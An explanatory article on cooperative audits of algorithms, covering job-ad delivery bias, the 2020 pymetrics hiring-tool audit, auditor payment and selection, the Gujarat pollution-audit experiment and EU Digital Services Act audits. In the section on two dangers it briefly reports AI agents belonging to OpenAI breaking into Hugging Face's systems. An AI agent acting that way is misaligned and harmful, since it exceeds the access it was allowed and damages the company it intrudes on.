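# Cooperative audits of algorithms: giving auditors special access while keeping them independent

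## What a cooperative audit is and when to choose one

In a cooperative audit, outsiders examine a company's algorithm with the company's knowledge and help. The company gives the auditors special access, which can include data, code, interfaces, staff time or prices that ordinary users and customers do not get. Both sides also accept rules meant to keep the auditors independent, so that they can choose their tests, reach their own conclusions and publish them without the company controlling or rewarding them.

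A cooperative audit is a kind of algorithm audit. *Algorithm Audits*, a Northeastern University web page where the computer scientist Christo Wilson's group publishes its audit contracts, defines an algorithm audit as an independent evaluation of whether a system does what its owner says it does and whether it has hidden flaws that could make it unfair or biased. Researchers have audited search engines, ride-hailing prices, face recognition and hiring software, mostly without asking the companies.

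### How a job ad finds its readers

Suppose a software firm pays a social media platform to advertise a job. The firm asks for an audience with as many women as men, but most of the people who see the ad are men. Has the platform discriminated?

An advertiser writes an ad and sets a target audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Whenever a member of that audience opens the site, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The platform weighs each bid together with its prediction of how relevant the person will find the ad. The ad delivery algorithm makes these choices, and so determines which people in the target audience see the ad.

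*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) lists four possible sources of an imbalance between the men and women who see a job ad. The firm may have chosen a lopsided audience. It may have set the campaign to aim for clicks, in which case the ad will reach more of whichever group clicks more. The ad delivery algorithm may have learned from past clicks that men respond more often to ads for technical jobs. Finally, more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have been bidding more for women's attention. To attribute the imbalance to the algorithm, an auditor has to rule out the other three sources, and how easily the auditor can do that depends on the kind of audit.

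### Outside audits and the rule of secrecy

In an outside audit, the auditor gets no help from the company and uses only what any user or customer can see. Computer scientists call this black-box access, meaning that the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs.

The audit method comes from studies in the 1970s in which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development measured racial discrimination in housing. In a common variant, researchers send employers two equivalent résumés, one from "Emily" and one from "Lakisha", and compare the replies. Such a study works only if the people being tested don't know about it, because an employer who knew could reply to both applicants.

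In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) applied the method, including its rule of secrecy, to internet platforms. They admitted that secrecy breaks the usual ethics of research, because nobody has consented and innocent people lose time, and held that only a question of great public importance can excuse it. They also expected conflict with the companies being audited, because an algorithm audit usually targets one company, whereas a housing study estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. They described five designs, which would apply to the job ads as follows.

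| Design | What the auditor would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the source code of the ad delivery algorithm | Companies keep the code secret, and code without its data reveals little |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users which job ads they saw | People misremember, and a survey cannot isolate the cause |
| Scraping audit | Send the platform repeated automated requests and record the results | It may breach the terms of service and US computer crime law |
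| Sock puppet audit | Create fake male and female accounts and compare their ads | It carries the same legal risk and feeds the platform false data |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit real people to use the platform and report the ads | Recruiting enough people costs money |

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourced audits were the most promising, partly because they believed in 2014 that human testers faced less legal risk than scripts. Auditors have since studied advertising platforms by becoming paying customers. Imana and colleagues bought real job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn and found a gender skew on Facebook that differences in qualifications could not explain. The ads cost close to $5,000, and the preparation took months. They deliberately avoided special access because they did not want audits in the public interest to depend on regulators with limited means or on platforms policing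 themselves.

Outside auditors cannot see what causes an algorithm's outputs. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), most empirical audits of platforms' recommender systems infer the algorithm's behaviour from its outputs and so give limited insight into the mechanism. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) add that one bad output can prove a violation of a precise rule, but when a system accepts a practically endless range of inputs, a few hundred clean outputs can establish compliance only with some probability. They also warn that auditors without a right to audit, from the law or from the platform, risk prosecution whatever they find.

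Evidence gathered without special access can still support a ruling against a company. The campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer in the case explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Facebook showed the ads selectively by sex. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules...*, reports that the institute accepted this research as enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. In February 2025 the institute held that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The French rights watchdog also found indirect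 discrimination in October 2025, a ruling Meta rejected, according to Reuters's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### Internal audits

A company's own employees run an internal audit, and they can see nearly everything. For the job ads, they could pull the record of each auction and check whether women missed the ad because other advertisers outbid the software firm or because the platform had predicted that women would ignore it. They can also audit a product before launch. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that an external audit that starts after a product is in use can delay the remedy while the harm spreads.

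In a well-known procedure for internal audits by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, auditors set the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, run tests, and finish with a stage of reflection. The procedure assumes that auditors have access to design documents and engineers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* contrasts this with its own audit, which was done from outside the company with only part of the code.

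Companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and *Can AI be Auditable?* cites research in which outsiders did not regard such audits as credible or independent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that the employees with enough technical skill to audit a safeguard may recently have helped to design it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that some companies nonetheless call their internal audit teams "independent" because they are somewhat separate from the product teams.

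### Where the cooperative audit came from

In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University audited the hiring software of a start-up called pymetrics. The auditors were not employees, but they had access to the company's source code and internal documents, so the audit was neither purely internal nor purely external. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues called it a cooperative audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), and thought it might be the first publicly documented fairness audit of a willing private company by an outside team.

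A cooperative audit most closely resembles the code audit among the five older designs, and it fixes that design's worst weakness when the company provides data along with the code. But it breaks the rule of secrecy because the company knows about the audit. Wilson and colleagues responded by keeping some secrecy, so pymetrics knew that an audit was under way but not which tests were coming. Sandvig and colleagues had already imagined a similar arrangement, in which trusted experts would hold companies' code in escrow and a company might expect audits without knowing what the auditors were looking for.

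Keeping the tests secret makes it hard for a company to prepare for them. It offers much less protection against a company that shows auditors a cleaned-up version of the system it runs. Wilson and colleagues say they assumed good faith and used a live demonstration as a partial check.

A month after that paper appeared, Imana and colleagues applied the idea to advertising platforms. They asked what further data or functions a platform could offer auditors without compromising their independence. They cited the cooperative audit as one attempt to balance access and independence, and suggested that platforms offer auditors a discount on ads. They also warned that advertisers might pose as auditors for commercial gain. For the software firm's vacancy, special access could mean delivery figures split by gender, or the relevance predictions behind them. The auditors would control the tests and,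 under a good contract, the report, though the company would control what they saw.

How independent a cooperative audit is depends on its terms. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade independence on a scale. The lowest grade is people reviewing their own work, and the next is review by a second team under the same management. Above that is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, where they place most third-party algorithm audits today. The top grade is for an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the company and has enforceable rights of access. A cooperative audit can reach either of the top two grades. An outside auditor fits the scale badly because it takes no money from the company but has no right to see the company's records.

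### Two opposite dangers

Special access creates a relationship between company and auditor, and it can go wrong from either end.

A company may compromise an auditor's independence without offering a bribe. Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment never depend on an audit's results, but they add that this is not enough, because an auditor may still feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. The terms of an audit can also give the company control over what auditors examine and publish, even when the auditors are entirely trustworthy. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only external investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on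 seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

The auditor may also misuse the access. Someone who had seen a platform's relevance predictions could learn how to win ad auctions cheaply and sell that knowledge to advertisers, and a careless auditor could expose the users behind the data. Goyal and colleagues point out that just querying an AI model can be enough to reverse-engineer some of its characteristics or extract training data.

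Protecting against one of the two dangers tends to increase the other. A company worried about leaks will want to vet the auditors, keep the data on its own machines and read the report first, but each of these measures also gives it a way to influence the audit. An auditor who refuses them all stays independent, but asks the company to trust an outsider with trade secrets and other people's personal data.

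### When special access is worth its price

The choice should start from the question the audit has to answer. Goyal and colleagues trained thousands of small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and simulated auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. For measuring how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and computing power helped far more than seeing its internal workings. For catching a developer who had answered a query with the response to a different input, auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance. These were toy systems with five input features each, so the results suggest which kinds of access help more reliably than how much they help.

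For the job ads, this means that an auditor who only wants to measure the gap between men and women can probably do so from outside, given enough ads and a way to tell who saw them. Finding out who saw them can be hard. LinkedIn's reports gave advertisers no breakdown by gender in 2021, and supplying one would help this auditor more than opening the platform's code. An auditor who wants to know why the gap exists, or whether the company's safeguards would catch it next time, needs deeper access.

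A cooperative audit also needs something definite to test. Wilson and colleagues attribute much of their success to pymetrics having already written down practices that outsiders could check. If a platform promises "fair" job ads without defining "fair", the auditors have nothing to measure against, and the company can choose a convenient definition after seeing the results. The company also has to agree in writing, before work starts, that the auditors will choose the tests and can publish unfavorable findings. Without both concessions, the company benefits from the auditors' reputation and the auditors get little in return.

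If the company refuses such terms, or there is good reason to think it would alter the system for the audit, an outside audit is better. It is also the only way to audit an unwilling company without legal compulsion. Willing companies are unlikely to be a representative sample. Sandvig and colleagues expected the strongest resistance from guilty companies, and imagined that a "virtuous" one might consent to an audit to build trust. Good results from cooperative audits are therefore weak evidence about the companies that declined. A company can still cooperate after an outside audit. A platform that faces a presumption of discrimination, as Meta did in the Netherlands, has a new reason to open its records.

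## A complete example: the 2020 audit of the hiring company pymetrics

The pymetrics audit is unusually well documented. Northeastern University has published the contract, the work plan, the lead auditor's non-compete agreement and a budget of the team's approximate spending alongside the final report, so readers can compare what the auditors promised with what they did.

Founded in 2013, pymetrics sold employers a way to screen job applicants with games instead of résumés. An employer asked 50 to 100 of its best performers in a given job to play twelve online games, which pymetrics had derived from psychological studies. A pymetrics data scientist then trained a model, a program that learns from examples, to distinguish these employees' play from that of other people in the pymetrics database. Applicants for the job played the same games, and the model rated each applicant "highly recommended",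 "recommended" or "not recommended".

The company promised to test every model for fairness before an employer used it. It ran the model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their gender and race, and compared how often people of each gender and race passed. If the model failed this fairness test, the data scientist looked for a version that passed it. If there was none, pymetrics released no model. The auditors set out to check this promise.

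### The four-fifths rule

The company's test came from guidelines that US regulators issued in 1978. It uses the impact ratio, which is the lowest pass rate of any group divided by the highest. A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a warning sign of discrimination.

Suppose a model recommends 36% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The ratio is 30 divided by 36, or 0.83, and the model passes. If it recommends only 28% of the women, the ratio falls to 0.78 and the model fails.

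The ratio can change with the pass mark. The company usually set one mark at the 50th percentile of scores, for "recommended", and another at the 70th, for "highly recommended", and it promised a ratio of at least 0.8 at both. The rule is still a modest standard, because it allows one group's pass rate to be up to a fifth lower than another's and does not measure whether the people recommended do the job well. Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, called it a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" in an interview with Fortune (2019).

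### Money, secrets and the right to publish

Under the contract that Northeastern University and pymetrics signed in March 2020, the company paid $104,465 in three equal instalments. The first was due on signing, the second on 30 April, and the last within 30 days of the project's planned end on 31 July. The auditors had 60 days from 31 July to deliver their final report. The money went to the university as a research grant, not to the auditors personally.

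The auditors hesitated to accept payment because they worried it would cast doubt on their objectivity. But they also thought that working for free would set a bad precedent, which few academics or journalists could afford to follow, and the graduate students on the team would have gone unpaid. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics paid in full before it received the findings, so the company could not make payment depend on a good result.

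The contract could have done more to ensure that pymetrics paid in full before it learned the findings. The last payment was due by 30 August and the report by 29 September, but no clause made the report conditional on payment. The attached work plan also called for a meeting after the research ended, where the auditors would tell pymetrics their main conclusions. In principle, the company could have heard bad news while it still owed a third of the fee. It would have had no right to withhold the money, but the university would have been in a weaker position than if it had already been paid. A contract can avoid this problem by requiring the last payment before any discussion of findings.

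Either side could also end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Because the project lasted about four months, pymetrics had little chance to escape a bad result by cancelling.

Thirty days before submitting anything for publication, the auditors had to send it to pymetrics. During that time the company could point out trade secrets for the auditors to remove, and ask for up to 30 more days to file a patent. It could not edit the text or limit its circulation in any other way. If the findings were negative, the company could start repairs at once and have the auditors describe them in the report. The auditors modelled the delay on computer security, where researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they announce it. The company could also give its clients the finished report, but only unedited, and use the university's name in an initial press release.

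Before the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, saw any code or data, pymetrics required him to sign a non-compete agreement promising not to work for any of its competitors. This helped keep the company's secrets from rivals, but it did not protect the audit's independence. The contract had no clause against a job offer from pymetrics itself, which could tempt an auditor just as much as an offer from a competitor.

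The university also had to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the project's end. This protected the people who had played the games, but it also meant the auditors could not recheck the data if somebody later questioned their results.

### Five questions and a list of exclusions

The auditors settled on five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule in the way the company's documents describe?
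2. Do the models use a player's race or gender as an input?
3. Could corrupted or deliberately biased data slip an unfair model past the test?
4. Do the company's safeguards catch mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Do the steps that prepare the data, such as filling in missing values, make the test misleading?

Before work began, the auditors and pymetrics agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the categories of race and gender, or the company's practice of testing for bias only after training a model. They also agreed not to examine combinations of categories, such as Black women. The company had shown some interest in combinations but saw a legal risk. It might have had to choose a less accurate model to meet a standard that US regulators did not recognise, which could have given someone grounds for a dispute.

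The auditors left out other matters, such as whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, because they lacked the expertise. "I'm not a cognitive scientist," Wilson said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022).

Pymetrics said that it re-tested its models every year on the people who had actually applied, and that it withdrew any model that failed. The auditors did not audit these re-tests, and that exclusion turned out to matter a great deal. In the work plan, the company had offered to walk them through its review of models that had been live for 12 months.

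### What the auditors saw, and what they kept to themselves

The audit began with a day of briefings, held remotely because of the pandemic. Company staff demonstrated their tools, handed over internal manuals and explained how they built models.

The company then set up a virtual machine, a rented computer that users reach over the internet, and loaded its code and data onto it. The auditors agreed to do all their analysis there to prevent leaks. They did not have to pay for computing, but the machine limited their work. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues mention in their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that it lacked the memory for larger versions of some tests. Whoever runs such a machine may also be able to record what its users do, and the contract had no clause against that.

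Data scientists at pymetrics built each model in a notebook, a document that combines code with results and notes. The auditors received eight:

| Notebooks | What they contained | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The blank template from which staff started each project | No choice needed |
| 5 | Completed projects from the previous six months | The company, at random |
| 1 | A recent project in which the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test | Picked for those changes |
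| 1 | A completed project with all its data | The auditors do not explain how it was picked |

The auditors spent most of their time on the last one. The statistical results describe one of the more than 600 client projects the company had active in 2020.

The auditors kept their tests secret from pymetrics. By their account, the company knew only that they would examine how it trained and tested its models, and that they might use made-up data. During the briefings they asked only general questions. When they later needed technical help or more data, they did not explain why, and the company's staff did not press them.

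### What they found

The auditors read the code by hand and found that it correctly applied the four-fifths rule to seven groups: men, women, and White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial players. The training data contained no race or gender and no obvious stand-ins, such as postcodes. The code was the same in every completed notebook except one that pymetrics had adapted for a client, and the auditors made no claims about adapted models. These are the audit's firmest results because anyone who can read the code can check them.

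The auditors tried to make the system produce a biased model by acting as a dishonest employer who wants to favour the kind of people it already employs. Such an employer might submit only white men as its best performers, or have one person play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 employees. The auditors fed the system groups that contained too many white men, were too small or had wildly unbalanced scores. In some cases the software found no model that passed the four-fifths rule, and the process stopped. In others it found a model that passed despite the skewed data. The auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks.

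In these tests, the attacker was always a client, never pymetrics itself. The final check against every attack was the same test on the reference group, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that the group is representative.

The software let a data scientist train a model and upload it without running the bias test, and the live system would not repeat the check. The company relied on employees to make sure the test was done. The data scientist filled in a checklist of more than 100 questions, copied the pass rates into it and justified any departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed everything before release. The auditors judged that this gave reasonable assurance, since two employees would have to conspire to release a biased model on purpose. They gave no figures on how often reviewers had caught errors, so their judgement is more about the procedure's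 design than its record.

Players sometimes skipped a game or lost their connection, which left gaps in their data. The company filled each gap with the median, the middle value among all players. That could be unfair if some groups had more gaps than others or played differently from the average, and the auditors found both. Black players had more missing values than other groups. Depending on the statistical test, men and women differed significantly on 30% to 47% of the measured traits, and racial groups differed significantly in 18% to 33% of comparisons.

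To see how much harm the median did, the auditors took the 8,120 players in the reference group who had complete records, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random, and filled the gaps in seven ways. They compared the results with the true values. The median performed worst, and the best method used decision trees, which predict a missing value from a series of yes-or-no splits on the other values.

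The company's model passed the four-fifths test anyway. The auditors re-tested it on reference data with the gaps filled in each of the seven ways, and the ratio between groups' pass rates always stayed above 0.8 at pass marks up to the 80th percentile. They concluded that the company's crude method had not produced a false pass.

The auditors also trained new models on the improved data. The decision-tree model was the fairest, but its recall (the share of good performers it correctly identified) was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the company's model. A model using extra trees, a related method, was about as fair as the company's model and had a recall of 0.77. The auditors suggested that pymetrics might do best to switch to extra trees, but warned that the result might not hold for other clients' data.

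**The reference group** was the weakest point, and the auditors admitted they could not audit it directly. It contained only people who had applied to the company's earlier clients and had chosen to report their race and gender. Applicants for a new job could be quite different.

The company said it had compared its records with those of four clients, covering about 40,000 people, and found no sign that some groups were more reluctant than others to answer the survey. It also said that its players came from 191 countries and that its models covered 16 of the 23 major groups in a US classification of occupations. The auditors did not check these claims independently.

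The company also told the auditors that more than 75% of players answered the survey. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later analysed pymetrics records from December 2018 to December 2022 and found that only 40% of applicants had reported a race. The figures may both be right, because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked about race. If that explains the difference, the reference group also left out everyone who had applied to an employer that did not allow the question, and the auditors had not listed that gap.

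### How well the claims of independence hold up

The tests were less secret than the auditors' account suggests. The work plan was part of the contract, so pymetrics had it before the audit began. It described experiments with training groups that were "100% white men" or 90% white men, which is close to how the auditors later tried to produce a biased model. A dishonest company could have prepared for that test. This probably did little harm here, because the auditors found the same checks in notebooks from earlier projects. The missing-data tests, which revealed the most problems, were more of a surprise because they do not appear in the work plan.

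The auditors did not draw the sample of notebooks themselves but trusted the company's report that it had picked five at random. Wilson and colleagues justify assuming good faith by noting that pymetrics had agreed to full transparency. The live demonstration gives some evidence that the code was real, though there are stronger ways to detect a substitute. It cannot show that the five projects were typical. An auditor can easily remove this doubt by asking for a numbered list of all projects and drawing the sample from it.

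The auditors defend the limits on their questions by noting that regulators had proposed the four-fifths rule, and that an audit needs a fixed standard to test against. Both points are fair, but passing meant only that pymetrics correctly applied a rule of its own choosing before releasing a model. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli described the audit's purpose as making sure the company's tests had no disparate impact on race or gender, but the auditors had not measured the effect on real applicants.

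Four of the paper's eight authors, including Polli, worked for pymetrics. The authors state in a footnote that company staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The contract had called only for a report that the company could give its clients, and the two sides decided to write the paper together after the audit was over.

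The audit team wrote that earlier report alone, and it differs from the joint paper on one result. In the paper, the authors write that they could find no alternative model that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance", and they omit the details for brevity. In the report, Wilson and colleagues describe the fairer model with lower recall and the equally fair model with slightly higher recall. The authors may have meant only that no model was clearly better on both counts, but someone who read only the paper would not learn that a fairer model existed or that the auditors had recommended considering a different method.

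The public version of the report also omits a section on how pymetrics trains its models, which the auditors removed at the company's request. The contract allowed this, and the auditors marked the gap and explained the reason. Outsiders can see the company's influence on the audit mainly because the auditors published so much. Without the work plan and the separate report, nobody outside could have noticed the problem with the secrecy or the difference between the two texts.

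### What critics said

Early reactions compared the audit with one at HireVue, another hiring-software company, where auditors had reviewed documents about a single assessment without analysing the company's data themselves. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judges the pymetrics audit much more thorough. It also makes two criticisms: auditors should generally not assume good faith, and the pymetrics auditors had not disclosed bias statistics for finished models. The audit report does include a graph of impact ratios for the one model that came with data, but the second criticism holds for all the others.

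Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told a reporter for The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before release. She was not talking about pymetrics, but she would presumably have objected to its 30-day review, even with the ban on edits.

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, criticise the pymetrics audit as an example of work limited to a narrow set of concerns that the developer had fixed in advance. They argue that an audit of a hiring tool should also examine the assumption behind it, in this case that how people play games predicts their success at work. If that assumption is wrong, a tool can treat every group equally and still reject people for no good reason. The auditors had raised the same question, and urged pymetrics to publish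 its studies of whether the games worked, which they had seen only in confidence.

Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, an organisation that certifies AI auditors. He went further, telling HR Brew that reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue were "a consulting gig", not audits. In his view, a real audit must follow independent standards, be done by certified practitioners and give the company no feedback.

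### What became of the company and its tool

The company was sold in August 2022 and now belongs to Harver. In 2023 its tool was audited under a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. This audit came closer to Carrier's description. The lead auditors were certified by ForHumanity and worked to written criteria, but they saw much less than the 2020 auditors had. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), pymetrics ran the bias tests itself, and the auditors interviewed staff, inspected documents and looked at samples of the data. The company pooled a year of results from many employers, in which Black applicants had an impact ratio of 0.915, and the tool passed. Harver has since published figures in which the tool selected women and men at almost the same rate.

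Pooling results across jobs can hide discrimination. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall pass rates for men and women could still be equal. Bommasani and colleagues used this example to explain why they examined each position separately. Pymetrics had given them 4 million real applications to 156 employers, under publication terms much like those of the 2020 contract.

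With all positions pooled, the tool recommended 52.5% of applications from Black candidates and 58.3% of those from White candidates, well within the four-fifths rule. But when positions were examined individually, 82 of the 772 with enough data, or 10.6%, fell below the rule's 0.8 threshold for Black applicants by a margin too large to attribute to chance. About 26% of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed. The researchers also examined combinations of race and gender, which the 2020 audit had excluded, and found that 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver did not respond to a request for comment.

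These findings do not contradict the 2020 audit. Its auditors had confirmed that the company's standard process tested each model on a reference group before release, whereas the later researchers measured results for real applicants. A model can pass with the reference group and fail with applicants if the two groups differ, as the auditors had warned. Client-specific changes may also be part of the explanation, because the 2026 data could include models that pymetrics had adapted for particular clients, which the auditors had excluded.

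The company's yearly re-tests should have caught many of the failing models. In an internal manual that the auditors quote, pymetrics instructed its staff to test each position and location separately. But the audit excluded the re-tests, so the auditors never learned whether staff followed the manual or what the results were. Anyone who copies this audit should ask for the re-test results for each position before signing a contract that excludes them.

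## Choosing and paying the auditor

Pymetrics chose its auditors and paid their university for the work. Most companies that commission an audit also choose and pay the auditor, but someone else could do either one instead.

| Arrangement | Pressure that remains | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | The auditor wants this client, or the next one, to hire it again | Auditors known to be severe, and thorough ones who charge more |
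| The company gives a grant to a university | The university may hope for more grants, and the researchers for more data | Journalists, campaign groups and others without a university post |
| A neutral fund pays | The auditor depends on the fund and its donors, and a company that still chooses can pick someone lenient | Auditors whom the fund's managers don't know |
| A regulator or a lottery assigns the auditor | The auditor wants to stay on the approved list, and a regulator may have political reasons to be gentle or harsh | Anyone without official approval |
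| The auditor works unpaid | The auditor still needs the company's permission to continue, and needs donors of its own | Anyone who cannot afford to work for nothing |

Companies nearly always choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

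The alternatives are rarer. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, imagine non-profit auditors who support themselves with other income and pass their audit fees on to other organisations in the field. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 already allows the media regulator, Ofcom, to name a "skilled person" to report on a platform, or to approve the platform's own candidate. But Ofcom expects to use this power mainly in serious cases, and the Act barely addresses independence, so the auditor's independence depends heavily on whom Ofcom picks. Some assessors who work inside AI companies take no fee, but they still need the companies to give them access.

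### The Gujarat experiment

Strong evidence on how these choices affect auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its more polluting factories have had to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one would cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample.

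Together with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
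4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the college engineers to a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

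The ordinary audits greatly overstated compliance. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants kept within the legal limit for airborne particles, and most of their readings fell just below it. The back-checks found 59% of readings above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, compared with 56% in the back-checks.

Under the new rules, the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

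The improvement was not due to better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it. The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful when the incentives changed, which is evidence against some researchers' suggestion that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

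About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was ready to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

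A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the drop, so its size is less certain than its direction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. They also argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor can take a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checks. Back-checks alone leave lenient auditors with more customers, and a lottery achieves little if the fee does not cover the work. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The researchers followed the plants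 for only two years, and warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### How far the results carry over to algorithms

The Gujarat auditors measured physical quantities by a standard procedure and compared them with legal limits, so a second team could repeat the work within days. Some algorithm audits can also be repeated. For example, a second team could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records, or buy the same job ads again. But an open-ended search for flaws is hard to score this way, because two good auditors may find different problems, and a bonus for agreement would discourage both from looking in new places.

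Algorithm auditors, at least for the largest companies, are also scarcer than the auditors in Gujarat, where 42 firms took part in the first year. Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) dominate the auditing of big corporations, and Terzis and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which they served 497 of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. A lottery among these four would often pick a firm that already does business with the company. Auditors also need time to learn a complicated system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such cases.

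A regulator that could close factories backed the reform in Gujarat, but a start-up that volunteers for an audit can refuse to have its auditor chosen by lottery. A willing start-up can still copy most of the design by contract. It could pay the full cost in advance to a third party, let that party draw the auditor from a list, and set aside money for a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests.

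The reform gave auditors a reason to report what they measured, but it could not guarantee that their measurements were typical. Factories under both sets of rules knew the dates of the audit visits, so they could run their filters harder on those days.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union chose a more conventional design for online platforms. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules, defines the auditor as an organisation that the platform "has contracted" (text as reproduced by the legal website Eurlexa). The platform therefore chooses and pays the auditor.

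Article 37 tries to protect independence with conditions on the auditor, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* sets out:

- **Other services:** the auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- **Length of engagement:** the auditor may not have audited the same platform under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years.
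- **Fees:** payment must not depend on the result.

The auditor must also have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics.

These conditions rule out the crudest conflicts of interest, but Gujarat's experience suggests they may not be enough. Gujarat limited firms to three years at a plant, far less than ten years, and false reports were still common. A ban on result-based fees doesn't stop an auditor from worrying about next year's contract. The rules also allow a firm that audits a platform's finances to audit its compliance. Terzis and colleagues noticed that the sentence allowing this was missing from the draft and appeared only in the final version. They asked whether PwC or EY would think carefully before publishing a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommender systems.

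Auditors found fault with nearly every service in the first two rounds of audits under the Digital Services Act. In the first round, in 2024, EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that all 19 services audited that year except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 21 services received negative opinions. Snapchat's opinion was positive with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat's was fully positive. The share of negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds.

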